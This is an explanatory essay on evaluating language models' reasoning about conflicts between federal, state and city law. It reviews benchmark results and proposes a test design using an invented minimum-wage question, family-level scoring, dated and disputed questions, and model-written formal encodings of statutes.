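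The scores for labeling claims understate how many labels the models got right, because a single wrong label fails the whole problem. On a measure that gives credit for each correct label, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97 out of 100 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61, below several much weaker models, and 25 at a lower reasoning setting. Its failed answers at that setting earned almost no partial credit, so many were probably missing or cut short.

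Every model in the table did better with last-link than with weakest-link. There is only weak evidence that this is because models compare just the two rules that clash and overlook the earlier steps. The two columns cover different problems, which may not have been equally hard. Deveci and colleagues put some of the same problems to Qwen3.5-4B under both principles. When they changed 60 weakest-link problems to last-link, the share it solved rose from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of 1.7 to 20 points. When they changed 60 last-link problems to weakest-link, the share fell from 23.3 to 20 percent, which could easily be chance. On some tasks, scores were higher with weakest-link. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found every point at which an argument failed in 73 percent of weakest-link problems but only 28 percent of last-link ones.

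In the reverse task, the model gets a set of rules and a list of desired results, and has to add preferences that produce those results. This resembles a lawyer's search for a maxim under which the client wins, as in Governatori and colleagues' example of the immigrant who wants to join the Italian army. Hardly any model could do this under the weakest-link principle. The researchers tested the eighteen models at various reasoning settings, for 42 combinations in all, and 31 of these solved at most two of the 60 problems.

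Training Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, with rewards for complete solutions, raised its success rate on unseen problems from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. Most of the gain came on tasks in which the model changes the rules to reach a requested result, where its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80 percent. On tasks that require analyzing existing rules, which are closer to answering a legal question, the rate rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent.

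Little of this carried over to rules in ordinary language. The trained model's score on BoardgameQA rose by about one point. On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning in plain English, its accuracy on questions about priority fell by 6.3 points. A model trained on ranked symbols may therefore be no better at applying a ranking in a statute.

### Obeying a ranking of instructions

Developers also train models to follow a ranking that puts system and developer instructions above a user's requests. Tests of this ranking check which instruction the model follows when two conflict. Judging a conflict between state and city law is a different skill. Instructions are addressed to the model, and it can often recognize the higher one by its position in the prompt. A statute and an ordinance are addressed to other people, and both may appear in the same user message. The model has to report what an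 employer owes, and the right answer may be that both rules apply or that no court has settled the matter. A model could always obey its developer over its user and still wrongly tell the city of Vista to pay California's prevailing wage, or it could explain preemption perfectly and ignore its developer's instructions. If an ordinance includes a claim that it overrides state law, the model should assess that claim rather than accept it, even if the ordinance comes last in the prompt.

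## Building and scoring a test of layered rules

A search in early December 2026 found no public benchmark that tests a model on federal, state and city law in a single question. One may exist inside a company or under an unexpected name, but researchers write as if none exists yet. Peskoff and colleagues, who released the national collection of local codes in June, leave conflicts between layers to "later releases and benchmark tasks". They also point out that none of LegalBench's 162 tasks involves a local ordinance.

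The closest thing to a test of layered rules is a Quebec study, *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026). It describes a program that checks texts against thirteen legal documents from Canada, Quebec, the city of Trois-Rivières and international bodies. The program classified all 15 test texts correctly, but these were statements by invented governments, such as one announcing an embargo on medicine exports, and none required deciding whether a city's rule gives way to a province's. For every text, the model received the same summary of three passages instead of the relevant laws.

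The rest of this section is therefore mostly a proposal. Nobody has built this test or run a model on it.

### Five versions of one wage question

Suppose an invented country has a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour. The state of Orvale requires $12, and the city of Tamsin, in Orvale, requires $14. A café in Tamsin with 20 adult employees asks how low a wage it may legally pay. The question stays the same in every version, but the legal texts supplied with it differ by a clause or two.

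| Version | What the texts add | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | The state act lets cities require more. | $14 | All three duties apply, and only $14 satisfies them all. |
| Express ban | The state act voids any city wage rule for private employers. | $12 | The ordinance is void, and $12 is the higher of the two figures left. |
| Savings clause | The same ban spares ordinances adopted before 2020. Tamsin adopted its ordinance in 2018. | $14 | The ban does not reach this ordinance, so the state and city duties both apply. |
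| Reserved local power | The state constitution ranks city ordinances on wages above state statutes. Tamsin's ordinance expressly permits a wage of $11. | $11 | The city's permission prevails over the state's minimum, and $11 satisfies the federal one. |
| Dispute | The state act does not mention cities. One trial court has held that it leaves no room for city wages, another that it sets a floor. No higher court has ruled. | Unsettled: $12 or $14 | Neither decision binds other courts. Paying $14 is safe either way. |

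The fourth version lowers Tamsin's required wage because, if it were still $14, a model that always chose the highest wage would answer correctly without taking the constitution into account.

A builder can find real counterparts for most of these. Alabama has the express ban. In *State and Local Governments Battle Over Who's the Boss*, a 2026 article for the employment law firm Littler, Chilco and Lavery describe two paid sick leave laws that make a useful contrast. Maryland's law left existing local ordinances in place, while New Jersey's displaced all 13 in that state. A test case based on New York law would catch a model that assumes every state minimum wage is a floor, because an appellate court there held in the 1960s that the state occupies the entire field.

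Chilco and Lavery's account of Ohio and Pennsylvania suggests a way to test whether a model knows how far a ban extends. Both states forbid local rules on wages and benefits, but neither ban covers fair employment practices. Ohio's four largest cities have pay equity ordinances, which may bar employers from asking applicants about their past pay or require them to advertise a salary range. Replacing a city minimum wage with one of these ordinances in a test question would change the correct answer from void to valid.

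The reserved power is harder to match because a California court has refused to let charter cities undercut the state minimum wage. A test builder would have to use the prevailing wage for work on Vista's fire stations instead. The experts' revisions in the Chinese benchmark LCR-CN could supply more near-identical pairs, provided nobody trains a model on one half of a pair and tests it on the other.

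### How the mix of answers changes the score

If the higher rule displaces the lower one in 80 of 100 questions, a model that always answers "the higher rule wins" scores 80 percent without reading the laws. The same model scores 25 percent on a test with four equally common outcomes: both rules apply, the higher rule displaces the lower, the lower rule prevails, or the law is unsettled.

A test could easily end up with too many cases in which a higher law displaces a lower one, because those are the cases people record. LawAtlas' *State Preemption Laws*, a dataset from the Center for Public Health Law Research, covers all 50 states from August 2019 to December 2024. It would be a convenient source of real questions, but it includes only express preemption. A test drawn entirely from the bans it lists would reward a model for always answering that state law governs.

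Balance still leaves some shortcuts. The next table shows how four rules of thumb would do on the four settled versions of the café question.

| Rule of thumb | Versions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the federal figure | None | 0% |
| Apply the state's figure | Express ban | 25% |
| Apply the highest figure | Floor, savings clause | 50% |
| Apply the city's figure | Floor, savings clause, reserved power | 75% |

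A model that always applied the city's rule would look fairly competent. One remedy is to add a floor version in which Tamsin requires only $11, so that the right answer is the state's $12. Another is to change the scoring.

### Scoring whole families

If the test gives credit only when a model answers all four settled versions correctly, every rule of thumb in the table scores zero. The stricter standard also lowers the scores of good models. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole family right with this probability:

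0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Real errors are probably not independent. Suppose a test has 100 families of four questions, and a model gets 40 of the 400 questions wrong. If each error falls in a different family, the model gets every question right in 60 families. If the errors fill ten families, it gets every question right in 90. The two scores together show more than either alone. A model that completes about 60 families fails one version in many of them, perhaps because it doesn't recognize a reserved power, while a model that completes about 90 handles most subjects well but fails completely on a few, such as zoning.

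The builder must also calculate the margin of error from the number of families rather than the number of questions. With 100 families and a score of 66 percent, the 95 percent margin is about 9 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 350 families. Vals AI's comparison used only 14 questions that spanned jurisdictions.

### A score for each step

A model can reach the right figure without doing the legal work, as the café in Lincoln showed. A test can locate the failure by asking the same question three times with more help each time:

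1. The model gets only the question and has to find the laws.
2. The model also gets the texts of the laws.
3. The model also learns whether the rules conflict, and has to decide what follows.

Suppose a model scores 40 percent unaided, 70 percent when given the relevant laws, and 95 percent when also told which of them conflict. Finding the laws accounts for 30 points of its errors and recognizing conflicts for 25, while it rarely makes mistakes in deciding which rule prevails. Someone who saw only the 40 percent score might try to improve the model's grasp of preemption when it mainly needs a better search tool.

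*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) takes a similar approach to changes in Chinese civil law. One set of questions gives the model a provision and asks which version of the statute it comes from. Another tests knowledge of the rules on which version applies. The main questions stay the same while the system instruction gives no hint, a weak hint or a strong one. In a test of layered law, the hint might be "Check whether state law allows this ordinance." A model that succeeds only with the hint can do the analysis but doesn't start it unprompted.

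### Invented places and real ones

A model could answer the Alabama question from memory, since newspapers covered Birmingham's wage dispute, but it can't have read about Tamsin. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a 2026 conference paper by Doyle and Tucker, shows why it matters whether a model could have memorized the answer. They gave models a legal rule and a simple set of facts on damages, hearsay or noncompete agreements. The rule was one that most states follow, few follow, or none has adopted. For each subject, they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts, designed so that changing the rule changed the result.

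The models did best with majority rules, worse with invented rules and worst with minority rules. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this order, because invented rules should then have come last. Doyle and Tucker suggest that the common rule interferes with the uncommon one, so a model told to apply a minority rule tends toward the rule most states follow. De Martim describes a related problem in legal databases, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between ordinary rules and rules about which rules are valid. Without the second kind, de Martim warns, a system cannot distinguish a valid norm from one that is merely common in its texts.

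Models have probably read many statements that the higher minimum wage applies. By Doyle and Tucker's reasoning, a model might then apply the higher wage even in a state that bans local minimum wages. A test builder can check for this by writing a second version of each real question with invented names and the same legal structure. A model that gets the Birmingham question right but the invented version wrong probably remembered the answer. A model that does the reverse can do the analysis but either doesn't know the Alabama act or is following the more common rule.

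A test that uses invented law can't measure whether a model can find an ordinance, and its texts have to state everything the answer depends on, including whether trial court decisions bind other courts. If they leave something out, a model can reasonably fill the gap with American law. A rule engine can check the answers, and Deveci and colleagues used two separately written programs to do this.

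### Dated questions

Colorado repealed its ban on cities setting their own minimum wages in 2019 (Briffault 2021), so the right answer about a Colorado city depends on whether the worker earned the wages in 2018 or 2026. Chilco and Lavery report that Bloomington, Minnesota, repealed its sick leave ordinance in April 2026 because of a later state law. A model that described the ordinance as preempted would therefore give the wrong reason for why it no longer applies.

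Each question needs a date, and when a law changes, the test needs questions set before and after the change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 312 expert-checked questions about German statutes. Without a search tool, the models did very badly on amendments made after their training. Web search helped unevenly, and it led models to prefer newer provisions even when an older version governed the facts. A test with questions only about current law would miss this bias. Two retrieval methods that identified the date of the facts and filtered out other versions of the law improved results on every type of question.

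### What judicial disagreement does to a reference answer

How often judges disagree about preemption varies by court. In *The Partisan Dimensions of Federal Preemption*, Joondeph (2011) found that few preemption cases in the federal appeals courts had a dissent. In those few, Republican judges were much more likely than Democratic judges to vote for preemption.

Greve, Klick and colleagues (2016), in *Preemption in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts*, found that the Supreme Court's preemption cases had become much more likely to be contested than in earlier decades and that voting in blocs, once rare, had become common. Greve adds in his summary of the study that these cases are less often unanimous, or nearly so, than the Court's cases in general. The data stop in the early 2010s, and at least four of the nine justices then on the Court have since been replaced.

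The blocs are also less reliable when a state law obstructs a federal purpose. *An Empirical Study of Obstacle Preemption in the Supreme Court* covers fifteen years of such decisions and finds that the usual left-right alignments break down. The paper calls the Court's preemption decisions "notoriously unpredictable". So a test builder can't fill the gaps in this part of the law by assuming that judges will vote with their party.

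These studies concern federal law, but the café's question is about a state and its city. *State Government Preemption of Local Government Decisions Through the State Courts* (2018) examined 404 local governments whose ordinances faced challenges in state courts between 1996 and 2017. A difference in ideology between a locality and its state did not by itself affect whether courts struck down the ordinance. But where the state granted a lot of local autonomy, localities that differed ideologically from their state were less likely to lose. The study measured who won, and the search found no study of how often judges would disagree about the same state-city dispute. Klerman and Spamann's method, in which many judges decide the same file, could measure that.

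A binding decision settles the reference answer even if the judges were divided. Two California justices dissented in Vista's case, but the ruling for the city is still the law. Disagreement matters when no binding decision exists, because the reference answer is then only a prediction. *Silicon Formalism* raises the question of whether to measure a model against what judges do or against formal compliance with the law. A test builder can avoid mixing the two standards by recording whether each answer comes from clear text, a binding decision or a prediction. Only answers from clear text or a binding decision should count as settled.

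Several lawyers should also answer each real question independently. If they still disagree after comparing reasons, the question should be grouped with the disputed ones. Without this step, five of 100 reference answers might be debatable, and a model that scores 93 may be no worse than one that scores 96.

### Credit for "unsettled"

Yang and colleagues limited CrossLex to questions with one defensible answer. This makes scoring simple but leaves out disputed law, where a confident wrong answer could do a client the most harm. A test of layered law should include some questions whose right answer is "unsettled."

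The model then needs two ways to decline. It can answer "The courts have not decided this," which is a claim about the law and can be right or wrong, or "I cannot tell from these texts," which describes its own knowledge. If the test treated these as the same answer, a model with no information about Lincoln's lawsuit would get the same credit as one that correctly identified the case as pending.

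An answer of "unsettled" must also count as wrong when the law is clear. If a quarter of the questions are disputed, a model that always answers "unsettled" should score 25 percent. The test should report how many disputed questions the model correctly labeled "unsettled" and how many settled ones it mislabeled that way.

For full credit on a disputed question, the model should give both possible results, the argument for each, and the safe course, which for the café is to pay $14. The question must also specify whether the model should say what an employer must pay now or who will eventually win. In Lincoln, the injunction settled only what employers had to pay for the time being.

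### Having a model write the encoding

A developer can have a model translate the laws into formal rules and let a program apply the ranking, instead of asking the model for the answer. The program always ranks state law above city law, and anyone can inspect the steps it follows. The objection is that the model can still make mistakes when it translates the laws.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) studies one section of the federal tax code. A married couple who sell their home can exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax. If they have to sell early, for example because of a new job, they may get a reduced exclusion. The statute reduces one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but does not make clear which one applies when only one spouse meets the two-year requirement.

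Suppose the husband meets the 24-month residence requirement and the wife has lived in the house for only 12 months. If each spouse has a separate limit, the husband gets $250,000 and the wife gets $125,000, for a total of $375,000. If the couple share one limit and the shorter period counts, they get half of $500,000, or $250,000.

GPT-4o found this inconsistency with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase. Yadamsuren and colleagues ran each prompt once, so this is weak evidence about the model, which is also now old. They then had GPT-4o write the section in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. Comparing the result with an encoding by the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, with help from GPT-5, they found four errors:

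- The program contained only one of the two readings, so it could not report a conflict between them.
- It considered only how long a spouse had lived in the house, although the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exclusion even for couples who met the full requirement.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

The corrected program gave the expected results every time and found more cases in which the readings diverge. But its findings still depended on how the spouses' periods are combined under the shared limit, which the statute leaves open. With the shorter period the couple get $250,000, and with the longer one $500,000. With the average, 18 months, they get $375,000, the same as under separate limits, so the inconsistency disappears.

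The program also covered only the statute. Yadamsuren and colleagues note that a Treasury regulation has already settled the question in favor of separate limits. A program that reports an open conflict therefore gives a tax filer the wrong answer, because it leaves out the regulation, which ranks below the statute.

Larger tests also find errors in the translation. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models answer legal questions either directly or by writing Prolog for a program to run. On a hard set of housing questions, GPT-5.1 scored 47 out of 100 with Prolog and worked examples, and 18 when it answered directly. On yes-or-no tax questions, it scored 29 with Prolog and 54 when it answered directly, though the margins of error overlap. The housing questions also have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score around 50. The score of 18 suggests that Dou and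 colleagues' filter selected questions that models tend to get wrong, which makes the gain from Prolog hard to interpret.

They also examined the hard questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in Prolog on every attempt. In housing law, 94 to 97 percent of these failures came from applying the wrong rule, and the rest were programming bugs. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports a related weakness in translations into PROLEG, a language for legal rules. The models could not reliably separate a general rule from its subrules and tended to overgeneralize. In layered law, a program that treats a savings clause as part of the general ban will classify as void an ordinance that the clause preserves.

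*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the translation to the model. People divide a regulation into parts beforehand, with a model's help, and rank the parts in order of precedence: scope, special conditions, ordinary provisions, then general principles. The model answers narrow questions about each part, with an option such as "not sure", and ordinary code combines the answers. The table gives the percentage of cases judged correctly under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR.

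| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |

The gains on the AI Act may have little to do with precedence. The code for that law follows an existing compliance questionnaire, so the models got a legal expert's list of questions along with the method. On the GDPR, the three reasoning models in the table did worse, and always answering "prohibited" would have scored 76 percent.

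In one failure, the code turned doubt into a definite answer. Microsoft had told its users about changes to its privacy policy, and the reference answer was "permitted". Gemini answered that the users had not consented and gave an uncertain answer on whether a contract justified the data processing. The code found no provision that clearly permitted the processing and returned "prohibited". A program for layered law should report such doubt in its answer. It should also limit how often it does so, because the three models that Li and colleagues checked for this reported missing information in at least 98 percent of cases, which is too often to help identify the doubtful ones.

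ContextLens leaves out conflicts between different regulations, so it does not test the ranking of one government's law over another's.

The best reply to the objection is that an error in an encoding is easier to find and fix than an error in a model's answer. Yadamsuren and colleagues could name four mistakes and correct each one for every later case. A family of questions would help too, because an encoding that returns $14 for every version of the café question must be missing a clause. But the faulty tax program ran normally, and the researchers found its mistakes by comparing it with an expert's work, which does not exist for most city ordinances.

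Having a model encode the law as formal rules is therefore a reasonable method to test, but a poor source of reference answers for real law unless lawyers check the rules. For invented law, the builder can write the formal rules for Orvale and Tamsin first and then put them into ordinary legal language. The program's answer then does not depend on a model's reading of a statute, and a lawyer only has to confirm that the wording matches the rules.
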